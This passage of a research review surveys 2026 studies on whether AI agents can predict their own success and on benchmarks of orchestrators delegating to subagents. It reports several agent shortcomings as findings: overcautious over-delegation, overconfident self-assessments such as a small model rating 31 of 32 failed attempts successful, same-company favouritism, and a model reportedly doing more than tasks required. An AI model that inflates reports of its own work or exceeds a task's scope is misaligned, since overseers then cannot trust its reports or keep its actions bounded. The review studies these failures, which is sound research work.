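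Estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, even though they were based on less information. The difference had the same direction in all three models, which Kaddour and colleagues consider suggestive, but it wasn't statistically significant in any of them. Three independent results would agree in direction by chance a quarter of the time, and these weren't fully independent because the models all worked on the same tasks.

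If the effect is real, it may arise because a finished solution looks convincing. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the forecaster put the chance of success at 45% and noted that the agent might not know the setting's exact name. After seeing a tidy solution, it put the chance at 82%, but the solution failed.

Kaddour and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a fix would work. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new data, and estimated 25%. The fix failed. On average, the instruction lowered estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points, but the models were still overconfident by 20 to 40 points.

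A lower average is useful, but an orchestrator deciding which results to recheck needs the estimates to fall more for failures than for successes. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell almost equally, by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. Simple recalibration, which adjusts the estimates to match past results, reduced the average gap between estimated and actual success rates to 1 point, compared with 30 points after the search for bugs.

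For the other two models, the search may have added information. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, but neither difference was statistically significant. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. Recalibration costs almost nothing but requires a record of similar tasks, whereas an instruction to look for bugs can be used from the first task.

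Favouritism towards their own work can't be the main cause of the models' overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own solutions an average success estimate of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own solutions 72% and GPT's 91%.

### What choices reveal

A model's stated confidence, such as 80%, may come from what people usually write about such questions and have little connection to the model's own abilities. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, does not ask models for a figure. It borrows a method from animal research, in which an animal can skip a trial when it is uncertain.

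In the Delegate Game, a model faces a series of hard questions and either answers each one or passes it to a simulated teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. The model first sees the teammate's results on 50 other questions, so it can judge how good the teammate is. Ackerman had already tested the model on all of the game's questions, and a model that can assess itself should mostly delegate the ones it got wrong.

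Some questions look hard to anyone, and a model could delegate these without knowing anything about itself. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty when measuring how strongly delegation in the game was linked to wrong answers in the earlier test. A value of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Many of the 17 models scored significantly above 0, and newer models tended to score higher, but the highest score on any of the four sets of questions was about 0.3.

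The models judge themselves poorly partly because they have little information about whether their answers are right. In the models that make their answer probabilities available, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Delegation correlated more strongly with these probabilities than with correctness, at almost 0.5 for the best model. The models therefore seem to make some use of an internal signal of uncertainty, but that signal is a mediocre predictor of correctness. They also changed their answers from the earlier test on nearly 30% of the questions they chose not to delegate.

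The models also relied on misleading clues. Several delegated more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. The team would usually have scored highest by always using whichever player was better overall. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 beat that policy, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two sets of questions.

Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. Their stated confidence depended more on visible signs of difficulty than their choices in the game did and, in most cases, less on their internal probabilities. A version without a teammate, in which a model gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, gave broadly similar results to the Delegate Game. But choices in that version more closely followed the models' guesses about how hard a question would be for people. The contracts in Barkan and colleagues' experiment have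 the same payoffs as that version, so some of the profit there could also have come from recognising difficult-looking tasks.

### When models delegate too much

The Delegate Game produced some of the clearest evidence of excessive caution. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the same project, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too many questions themselves. In the full study, OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record.

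Grok 3 sometimes did the reverse. In one set of examples, its teammate had answered only 5 of 50 questions correctly. Grok noted this and mentioned the answer it would have given, but handed over the question anyway. The models showed the same general pattern of caution and boldness when they had no teammate, so misjudging the teammate doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

A model that estimates its chances reasonably may still delegate too much if it requires too high a chance of success before attempting a task itself. Sonnet 3.5 declined half the contracts even though it forecast success too often. A developer who sees an agent delegate too much should therefore check its estimates before trying to make it more confident.

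A small change in wording can also affect whether a model asks for help. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, let models reason about a question and then inserted one sentence into the reasoning, stating either that the model felt confident in its answer or that it did not. The model then either answered or asked a tool for help. In nine openly available models, the sentence of doubt raised the rate of asking for help by a median of 20.6 points compared with the sentence of confidence. In larger models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

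However, the extra requests for help weren't concentrated on the questions where the models needed it. When a sentence changed a model's decision, the new decision suited the model's actual ability only 42% of the time, about 2 percentage points more often than if the changes had been random. Making an agent sound less sure of itself could easily stop it from keeping too much work, but it would then hand over many tasks it could have done.

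### Predicting one's own answer

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told that its previous answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. It must now choose a different answer, and it can avoid repeating itself if it can work out what it would normally say. Because models sometimes change an answer for no particular reason, Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version in which the model was told that its previous response had been lost.

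Many models changed their answers more often in the real game, but at best about half as often as they should have. Some may have done this by other means, such as choosing an implausible option or answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all the checks for such strategies on both sets of questions.

The models ranked differently than in the Delegate Game, which suggests that the two games test separate skills. For delegation, an agent's ability to predict its own answers is less useful than its ability to predict whether they would be right. Predicting its own answers could help with coordination, though, since an agent that can do so has a good starting point for predicting a copy of itself.

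### Gaps in the designs

In their first two experiments, Barkan and colleagues turned off reasoning in the models that had it, because those models could otherwise have solved the whole task in their hidden reasoning before forecasting the result. The test required this, but agents in use often reason before they decide. In the SWE-bench experiment, where the tasks were too long to solve in advance, reasoning models did no better than the others. It is still unclear whether reasoning would help with the contracts. On short tasks, an agent that has to work out the answer before it can judge its chances also saves little by delegating.

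Sample size is a problem mainly for the SWE-bench Pro results. Each model had 22 to 35 successes, far fewer than the 200 that Van Calster and colleagues cite.

Most of these studies also compare each forecast with a single attempt, although an agent may solve a task on one try and fail on the next. An AUROC across many tasks can be high because the agent recognises hard tasks, even if it cannot tell which attempts have gone wrong. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated these abilities in an agent trained to give better estimates. From its first step, the agent could tell which tasks it would fail, but it had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The first ability helps with deciding whether to delegate, but an orchestrator needs the second to choose among several attempts at one task.

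The main limitation of these experiments is that the forecasters mostly work alone. The coding tasks offer no other agent to delegate to, so they can't show whether a model would recognise that a peer has a better chance. The Delegate Game has a teammate, but it is simulated, needs no briefing and returns nothing the model has to check. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave small models a choice between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. Prompting alone didn't produce reliable choices, so they turned to training.

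### Other kinds of work and newer models

Coding is convenient for these experiments because automatic tests show whether a solution works. There is less evidence from other fields. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale (2026) had four older models write science, technology, engineering and medicine tasks that they said they could do. Kale then changed the terms and numbers, translated the instructions into another language, and had experts remove tasks that had become harder. The models declared between 46% and 79% of the altered tasks infeasible.

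Kale concludes that the models had mistaken familiarity with the original tasks for ability. But the experiment didn't measure whether they could solve either version, so they may instead have been underconfident about the altered tasks. Either way, their judgements depended heavily on wording, which is worrying if an orchestrator rewrites a user's request before handing it on.

Two studies from late 2026 cover newer models. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested command-line agents on software tasks and some other jobs, such as machine learning. They compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model forecast its chance of success from the task description alone and then made 32 separate attempts, which measure its true chance much better than one attempt would.

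GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The small models were overconfident by between 22 and 41 points. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Developers who use small models as subagents to save money may therefore get the least reliable forecasts. The researchers measured overconfidence and Brier scores but not AUROC, so lowering the small models' estimates might recover some of the lost reliability.

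Judging finished work could be even harder for a small model than forecasting. On another task, Qwen gave itself an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts. When it reviewed those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successful.

The developers of the newest models provide little evidence on this question. Anthropic released a system card, a document reporting test results, for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's blog review of that card, Anthropic reported that the model checked its own work unproductively and misjudged the scope of tasks, doing more than was required. These are failures of self-assessment, but they don't provide a predicted success rate to compare with an actual one.

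The most recent forecasting test is in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each one in August 2026 and worked on them until the beginning of September. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that had already been settled or were faultily stated. The model had predicted that it would settle about 54 of the remaining 87, but it settled nine, with computer-checked proofs.

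The model's average forecast was a 61.7% chance of success, but it succeeded on 10.3% of the problems. This gap is larger than most of the coding studies found, probably in part because of how the model chose the problems. Problems chosen because a model rates them highly will include many that it overrates, much like the winner's curse in auctions. The researchers also found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof.

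The forecasts still had some value. Their AUROC was 0.71, but that figure is imprecise because the model solved only nine problems, some of them related problems settled by a single argument. The model gave 17 of the 87 problems at least a 75% chance of success and solved four of those (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%).

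## Benchmarks of an agent that hands work to others

Four benchmarks from 2026 involve real delegation, unlike most of the self-prediction experiments. In DecisionBench (May), an agent can call on other models. In SwarmBench (August) and MS-Eval (October), an orchestrator runs a team of subagents. DELEGATE-52 (April) tests the model that receives the work, measuring what happens to a document over a series of delegated edits.

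### DecisionBench: choosing a peer

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent solve a task alone or get help from ten other models. To delegate, the agent calls a tool named `call_model` with the peer's name, a description of the subtask and a spending limit. The peer receives only that description and its own standing instructions. Its answer goes back to the agent, which continues the task. The agent can make up to ten such calls. In some conditions it also has `read_profile`, a tool that returns a card on a peer's strengths and weaknesses.

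The pool has 11 models from seven companies, ranging from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax-M2.5. Each model takes a turn as the orchestrator, with the others as its peers. The 425 tasks come from three older benchmarks: GAIA (questions that require research and reasoning), τ-bench (customer service for an airline and a shop) and BFCL (sequences of calls to software functions).

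To judge whether an agent picked the right peer, the researchers first measured how well each model performed at different skills. They set aside a fifth of the original tasks and had every model attempt them. A program then used fixed rules to label the steps of each attempt with one of seven skills. A step that used a calculator, for example, counted as numerical computation. This gave each model a success rate for each skill. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 27 of 34 cases that involved numerical computation, but in only 12 of 22 that involved long inputs.

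When an agent delegates, the same program finds the most common skill label in the agent's work so far. The "best peer" is the one with the highest success rate for that skill.

| What the agent could learn about its peers | Delegations counted | Share sent to the best peer |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Cards with test results, on request | 122 | 29.5% |
| Cards with test results, on request and summarised in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% |
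| Cards written by two other language models, on request and summarised in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% |
| Cards compiled from public information, on request and summarised in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |

An agent choosing at random among its ten peers would pick the best one 10% of the time. Agents given only their peers' names did little better. When they could request cards, the share of delegations that went to the best peer doubled, but only because delegations to other peers fell from 291 to 86. Delegations to the best peer also fell, from 48 to 36.

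The prompt may be partly responsible. In every condition with cards, the prompt included instructions to delegate when a peer had a materially higher success rate, and not to delegate when the gain was worth less than the cost. Agents that saw only names didn't get these instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the cards from the effect of the instructions.

Gao and colleagues recommend giving agents profiles on request instead of including the profiles in the prompt. Both sides of this comparison had the same guidance, but the evidence is weak. If the delegations were independent, a gap as large as the one between 20.8% and 29.5% would arise by chance about 6% of the time, but they weren't, because a few models made most of them.

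The definition of the best peer also has problems. The cards with test results contain the same success rates that the researchers used to rank the peers, so an agent that read them had much of the information needed to identify the best one. It still chose a different peer in 70% of cases. Those choices may be more reasonable than they seem, because the agent couldn't know which skill label the program would apply. Of the 832 delegations counted in the four conditions with cards, 688 had the label "tool-call schema adherence", which means using tools in the correct format. This is the default label for any tool call that doesn't fit another category. An agent that wanted help with difficult reasoning could therefore be marked down for not choosing the peer that was best at formatting tool calls.

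### Why better choices did not improve the results

Task quality hardly changed between the condition with names only and the one with cards on request. The average score went from 40.7% to 40.8% on GAIA, from 53.6% to 53.9% on BFCL and from 69.5% to 69.4% on τ-bench. Costs fell slightly on all three.

The main reason is probably that the agents rarely delegated. On τ-bench, they did so 89 times in 7,260 attempts. On GAIA, agents that could request cards delegated 19 times per 100 tasks. If the cards led to a better choice in 15% of those delegations, they affected about three tasks in 100. Even if each better choice raised the chance of success by 20 percentage points, the average score would rise by only 0.6 points, which is too little for this experiment to detect.

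Individual models differed more. With cards on request, Gemini 3 Flash's GAIA score rose from 40.6% to 57.1%, and the share of its delegations that went to the best peer rose from 11% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on GAIA with every kind of card. Each combination had only one run, so some of these changes may not recur.

Several models favoured peers from their own company. GPT-5.5 made just 52 delegations, but it sent 19 of them (36.5%) to GPT-5.4, the only other OpenAI model in the pool. Random choice would have sent 10%. The Claude models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the other Google model less often than chance would predict.

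These ratios don't account for differences in ability between peers. Gemini 3 Flash chose Google's other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, about one and a half times as often as expected, but that may have been sensible, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 93% of the GAIA tasks when it was the orchestrator. GPT-5.5's preference for an older, weaker OpenAI model is harder to justify on those grounds.

### How much could perfect delegation add?

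Gao and colleagues also estimated how well the agents would have done with perfect choices by replacing the agent's result on each task with the success rate of the best peer for the task's most common skill. The last column assumes that peers achieve only 70% of their earlier success rates because the brief leaves out part of the background.

| Tasks | Actual score | Estimated ceiling | Gap | Gap with heavy loss of background |
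|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 67.5% | 27 points | 15 points |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | 84.8% | 15 points | 6 points |
| BFCL | 53.6% | 84.9% | 31 points | 19 points |

The gaps of 15 to 31 points rest on four assumptions: the agent hands the whole task to the right peer in a single call, the peer does as well as it did on the earlier tasks, the peer loses nothing by not having seen the agent's work, and the agent spends no effort on briefing or checking. The paper acknowledges all four and notes that delegating different steps to different peers might do better, so the "ceiling" isn't a strict maximum.

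The winner's curse probably makes the estimates too high as well, since some of the success rates are based on only about a dozen cases.

Most of the gain comes from replacing weak models with strong ones. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 17% on GAIA and could supposedly reach 80% by delegating everything, but a user could get much the same benefit by giving the task directly to the stronger model. The 80% ceiling therefore reflects differences between the models more than the value of teamwork.

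### MS-Eval: delegating too little or too much

Agents rarely delegated in DecisionBench, but the benchmark had no standard for how often they should have. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides one. It contains 166 office tasks, such as reading course records and turning them into a spreadsheet and a slide deck. Each task has an ideal delegation plan that specifies when to start subagents, of what type and for which subtasks. Under these plans, the orchestrator should use subagents in 89 tasks and work alone in the other 77.

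Two rates measure whether the orchestrator delegates at the right times:

under-delegation rate = tasks that call for delegation but get none ÷ all tasks that call for delegation

over-delegation rate = tasks that get delegation without calling for it ÷ all tasks that don't call for it.

GPT-5.6-Sol started subagents on 72 of the 77 tasks that didn't call for them, an over-delegation rate of 93.5%. It is easy to lower either the over-delegation rate or the under-delegation rate by letting the other rise. For example, an orchestrator that always delegated would have an under-delegation rate of 0% and an over-delegation rate of 100%.

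The hit scores measure whether the orchestrator delegates the right subtasks. Suppose the ideal plan for the bicycle report had five delegated subtasks, and the orchestrator delegated four, of which three matched the plan. Its precision would be 3 ÷ 4 = 75% and its recall 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ 1.35 = 67%.

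To find the matches, a language model labels each subagent's assigned task, so two subagents with different names can match if they have the same task.

The researchers also compare the team with a single agent on three counts: success, speed and cost. They measure speed in "critical steps". When several subagents work at once, only the slowest counts, so subagents that take 5, 8 and 12 steps add 12 critical steps. For success, the team's score is

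team's success rate ÷ (team's success rate + single agent's success rate).

For steps and cost, where lower is better, the single agent's figure is the numerator instead. A score of 50% means that the team and the single agent did equally well.

The combined index is the F1 score multiplied by the average of these three scores. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a precision of 52.7% and a recall of 25.2%, so

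F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 0.252 ÷ (0.527 + 0.252) = 34.1%.

It scored 56.4% for success, 50.3% for steps and 50.9% for cost, an average of 52.5%. Its index is therefore 0.341 × 0.525 = 17.9%. Scores on this index look low partly because an orchestrator that followed every ideal plan exactly, and did as well as a single agent on all three measures, would get 50%.

### Three orchestrators with different habits

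Ding and colleagues tested eight models, each in charge of specialised subagents such as a financial analyst and a report builder. The last column gives the difference from a single agent across all 166 tasks.

| Orchestrator | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | F1 | Index | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% | 24.6% | +4.2 points |
| Kimi-K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | 17.9% | +10.2 points |
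| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% | 15.6% | −21.7 points |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% | 6.3% | +3.6 points |

GPT-5.6-Sol delegated almost everything, and its team did worse than the single agent while costing $4.20 more per task. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent had failed, but failed 45 that the single agent had solved. The researchers attribute 33 of those 45 failures to a subagent's wrong or incomplete output, which later steps relied on. In one task, a data analyst subagent stopped after a few steps and returned an incomplete summary. The subagents that had to produce the spreadsheet and send the emails relied on this summary, and the team failed the task after 41 critical steps, whereas the single agent had solved it in 21.

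In another task, GPT-5.6-Sol started four subagents one after another, although they could have run in parallel. It needed 63 critical steps with the subagents, compared with 25 when it worked alone. GLM-5.3 ran its subagents in parallel on the same task and needed 23 critical steps, compared with 36 alone.

MiniMax-M3, by contrast, delegated on only 25 tasks, and it did worse than a single agent on those. Its overall success rate still rose, because 24 of the 26 tasks it newly solved involved no delegation.

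A team can do better than a single agent even without using its subagents. Unlike the single agent's prompt, the orchestrator's includes advice and examples on delegation, which may change how it approaches the task. Chance must also play a part, because the researchers compared only one team run with one single-agent run for each model and task, and counted the team run as beneficial if it solved the task with even slightly fewer steps or at slightly lower cost. Across all eight models, orchestrators that worked alone produced 305 beneficial cases and 254 adverse ones, which is not far from an even split.

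Kimi-K3 was the only orchestrator that beat a single agent on success, steps and cost, though it did not delegate on about half the tasks that supposedly called for delegation. It did not delegate in 89 of its 130 beneficial cases, and most of those 89 were tasks it solved more cheaply or quickly, not tasks it newly solved. Delegation seems to have improved its success rate more than its speed or cost. The team solved 17 more tasks than the single agent, and 11 of these extra successes came from the 57 tasks on which Kimi-K3 delegated. On those 57 tasks, it saved only about 1% of critical steps and 4% of the cost.

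The index nevertheless ranks Kimi-K3 below three models that did not reduce costs, because Kimi-K3's delegations matched fewer of the ideal plans. A user who cares about results would probably prefer Kimi-K3 to GLM-5.3, which ranks first.

Comparisons between different companies' models also need care. Every model ran in a version of Kimi Code, Moonshot's own harness, at its default reasoning setting, which was "max" for Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 but "medium" for GPT-5.6-Sol.

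How often an agent delegates also depends partly on which subagents its harness provides. DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated on 49 tasks when it had only general subagents (a planner, an explorer and a coder). When the researchers split the explorer and the coder into six specialists, it delegated on 118 tasks. Its under-delegation rate fell from 52.8% to 16.8%, but its over-delegation rate rose from 9.0% to 57.1%. A developer may therefore be able to change an agent's tendency to delegate without changing the model.

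### Ideal plans, but no more successes

In a further test, Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the ideal plans and told it to follow them. It followed them closely, with an F1 score of 92.5%. Compared with a single agent, the team solved about as many tasks (a success score of 49.6%) and took roughly 13% fewer critical steps (a step score of 53.5%), but cost more than three times as much (a cost score of 23.6%).

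Running subagents in parallel makes work both faster and more expensive. When five subagents read five sets of records at once, only the slowest adds to the critical steps, but the user pays for all five. Each subagent also has to read its own instructions and background, which a single agent reads once.

The lack of extra successes is less surprising because the researchers wrote the plans to allow as much parallel work as possible and to keep bulky search results out of the orchestrator's context window. Neither helps much if a single agent can already manage the task within its limits. The tasks that "call for" delegation under these plans are ones the researchers expected a team to do more efficiently, and the results suggest that they don't strictly need delegation.

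This is compatible with DecisionBench, where perfect delegation could add 15 to 31 points, because the two benchmarks offer different kinds of help. MS-Eval tests one model at a time, so its subagents have different instructions and tools but are no more capable than the orchestrator. In DecisionBench, a weak agent can pass its task to a much stronger model. By the delegation rule, handing work to an equally good peer is worthwhile only if it saves time or space in the context window.

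The two figures also differ in whether they include the losses from briefing and reporting. The MS-Eval figure includes them, because a model carried out the plans. The DecisionBench ceiling is a calculation that leaves them out. Testing how much of that ceiling agents can reach would require giving them the name of the best peer and letting them delegate.

### SwarmBench: splitting the work and combining the results

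Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models purely as managers. The orchestrator creates subagents, writes their roles and briefs, and assigns each a model from a pool of six fairly cheap ones, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The benchmark has 50 examples of each of eight tasks:

- solving olympiad-level mathematics problems;
- downloading a set of files from a mock website full of similar-looking decoys;
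- answering questions about more than 20 documents at once;
- reviewing a scientific paper from several perspectives;
- finding the cause of a software failure from logs and other records;
- collecting treasure on a hidden map, with scouts that find and open chests and carriers that bring them home;
- writing a long survey article from several papers;
- searching the web to fill in a large table.

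GPT-5.4 came first with an average score of 50.5% and was the best orchestrator on six of the eight tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed with 43.5% and did best on the paper reviews and survey articles. Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1 all scored between 40% and 41%. Qwen3-30B, the smallest of the Qwen models tested, came last with 25.2%.

The gaps among the middle models are too small to mean much, because scores had a standard deviation of about 1 to 1.5 points across five runs on some of the tasks. Two tasks, the software failures and the treasure hunt, also hardly distinguished the models, because no orchestrator scored more than about 10% on either.

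More subagents at once did not guarantee a faster result. The researchers measured the time saved by parallel work as

parallelism gain = total time spent on all model and tool calls ÷ actual duration of the task.

If an orchestrator works for 6 minutes and then three subagents work in parallel for 10 minutes each, they do 36 minutes of work in 16 minutes, a gain of 2.25. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash achieved the highest gain with a moderate number. Subagents that repeat each other's work can raise the gain without finishing the job sooner, so it is meaningful only alongside the actual duration.

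To find out where orchestrators go wrong, Gao and colleagues had a language model read records of their work and score them out of 100 on splitting the task, delegating the parts and combining the results. Combining scored lowest overall, and weaker models did especially badly at it. The drop was largest on the survey articles and web searches, where the orchestrator has to turn many partial results into a consistent whole. Typical faults on the judge's checklist are ignoring what a subagent returned and trusting one subagent despite conflicting evidence from another.

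This finding is plausible, and it fits the cases in MS-Eval where nobody questioned a faulty summary. But it depends on the judge using the same standard for all three skills. The judge's marks had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 with a human annotator's, but this doesn't show that the standard was the same. Like AUROC, a correlation would not change if the judge took ten points off every mark for combining results. The judge may well be harsher on this skill because it is harder to see. Starting a subagent leaves an explicit trace, while the judge's instructions describe combining results as "implicit" reasoning.

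SwarmBench can't test whether an agent knows when to delegate, because the orchestrator isn't allowed to use tools or do the task itself. The researchers also hid part of the task from it so that its own knowledge would affect the result less. The orchestrator has to delegate even a short calculation that it would have been right to do itself. A high score therefore shows that a model can coordinate other agents, but the model might still delegate far too often when it has a choice. Models released before and after GPT-5.4 can't be compared across the benchmarks on this point either, since GPT-5.6-Sol over-delegated only when it had a choice.

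### DELEGATE-52: what happens to the work

Even a well-chosen agent can damage the documents it is given. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this damage with 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. In the benchmark, a user delegates to one model, but a subagent that edits an orchestrator's files does much the same job.

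Checking thousands of edits by hand would be impractical, so the benchmark uses edits that can be undone. In one example, a model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense. In a fresh session, it is asked to merge those files into one, in date order. If it did both jobs perfectly, the result would match the original accounts. A program specific to each field then measures how similar the two versions are. For a recipe, the program ignores a change from 200 g to 0.2 kg of butter but deducts marks for a change from 200 g to 800 g.

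Ten such round trips make a chain of 20 edits, with no correction along the way. The researchers tested 19 models on this chain. The table shows the average share of the original content that survived for a few of them.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
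| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

The three best models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. A short test would have missed some of the differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two edits but were almost 16 points apart after 20.

Losses slowed over time. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% on the first round trip. If it had kept losing 5.7% of what remained on each trip, only 56% would have survived ten trips. In a longer test, 59% survived 100 edits. The edits repeat in these chains, so a document may become easier to preserve once its most fragile parts are gone.

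Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it preserves at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. Python was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) reached that level, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Much of the evidence on agents comes from coding, but subagents that edit code reliably may not edit a set of accounts equally well.

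Losses of at least 10 points in a single round trip, which the researchers counted as critical failures, caused at least 80% of the total loss in every model. Over 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one critical failure. An orchestrator that checks only an occasional edit could therefore see several perfect results and conclude that the recipient is reliable. Comparing the document before and after every edit would be safer, and a program can often do part of that by counting entries or adding up totals. Counting alone won't catch everything, because the best models mostly altered content, while weaker ones tended to delete it.

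Models did worse on longer documents. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the context window raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%, which supports the advice to give subagents only what they need. Four OpenAI models scored an average of 6 points lower in a basic harness with tools for reading, writing and running code than they did without tools. They often rewrote files themselves instead of using code to make a precise change.

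After the paper drew wide attention, Microsoft, where the researchers work, published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19–34% over 20 edits, and as less than 1% on average for Python. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with a simple harness, and emphasises that the benchmark doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted. According to Microsoft, commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools.

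That is reasonable, since few people would let a model edit their accounts 20 times without checking its work. But the clarification includes no measurements of how much those safeguards help. The figures may also be out of date, since the study predates GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

### What each benchmark counts as good delegation

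The four benchmarks give the agent different decisions to make, and each has its own standard for a good one.

| Benchmark | What the agent decides | Standard for judging it |
|---|---|---|
| DecisionBench | Whether to delegate, and to which model | Peers' earlier success rates on seven skills that the researchers defined |
| MS-Eval | Whether to delegate, which subtasks, and to what type of subagent | The researchers' ideal plans, with a language model to label the subtasks |
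| SwarmBench | How to split the task, which models to use and how to combine the results | The final result, plus a language model's marks for the process |
| DELEGATE-52 | How to carry out an edit | How much of the original document survives a round trip |

Some results don't depend on how good delegation is defined. GPT-5.6-Sol's team solved fewer tasks than a single agent and cost more. In DecisionBench, choosing better peers left task scores flat under any definition of "better". In SwarmBench, a program checks the downloaded files and counts the treasure. The losses in DELEGATE-52 depend on how the researchers weighted the parts of each document, but any reasonable weighting would count a missing entry in a set of accounts as a loss.

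Other results would change if the standard for judging them changed. The over-delegation rate of 93.5% depends on the judgement that 77 tasks were better done alone, and a researcher who cared more about speed might have classified the tasks differently. The share of delegations that went to the best peer depends on the skill labels and on advice in the prompt. The claim that combining results is the weakest skill depends on a language model's marking.

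None of the benchmarks requires the orchestrator to estimate its own chance of succeeding alone or a subagent's chance of success, which makes bad decisions hard to explain. GPT-5.6-Sol may start so many subagents because it underestimates its own ability, because it overestimates theirs, or because the examples of delegation in its prompt encourage it to. Each cause would need a different remedy. Asking for both estimates before every decision and running some tasks without the examples would help distinguish these causes.

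## Experiments with two coding agents on one codebase

Peer agents have no orchestrator to try to fit their results together, so each has to make its own work fit the other's. Programming is a convenient field for studying how well they do this, because software can combine two agents' changes and test the result. Two benchmarks from 2026 use this method. In CooperBench, the agents know they share a job and can message each other. In ParallACT, they work for different users and may not know about each other.

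### How CooperBench scores a pair

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each task is to add two features to the same version of the code. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in one or two files, and the researchers wrote tests for each one. They also wrote joint solutions to make sure that the features could coexist. In 77% of the tasks, however, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so two programmers who never talked would probably make incompatible changes.

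Each agent receives one feature to implement and a private copy of the code. It can't see its partner's instructions or files, but it can send messages, which appear automatically in the partner's next prompt. Each agent can take up to 100 actions.

When both agents finish, a program merges their changes with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Git compares each edited copy with the original. If the agents changed different parts of a file, Git keeps both changes. If they changed the same lines in different ways, it reports a merge conflict. The scoring program then tries keeping both agents' lines, and if that fails, it uses a small language model to try to resolve trivial conflicts such as different formatting. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

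For the single-agent baseline, one agent builds both features.

### Two agents did worse than one

All five models that Khatua and colleagues tested solved fewer tasks in pairs.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

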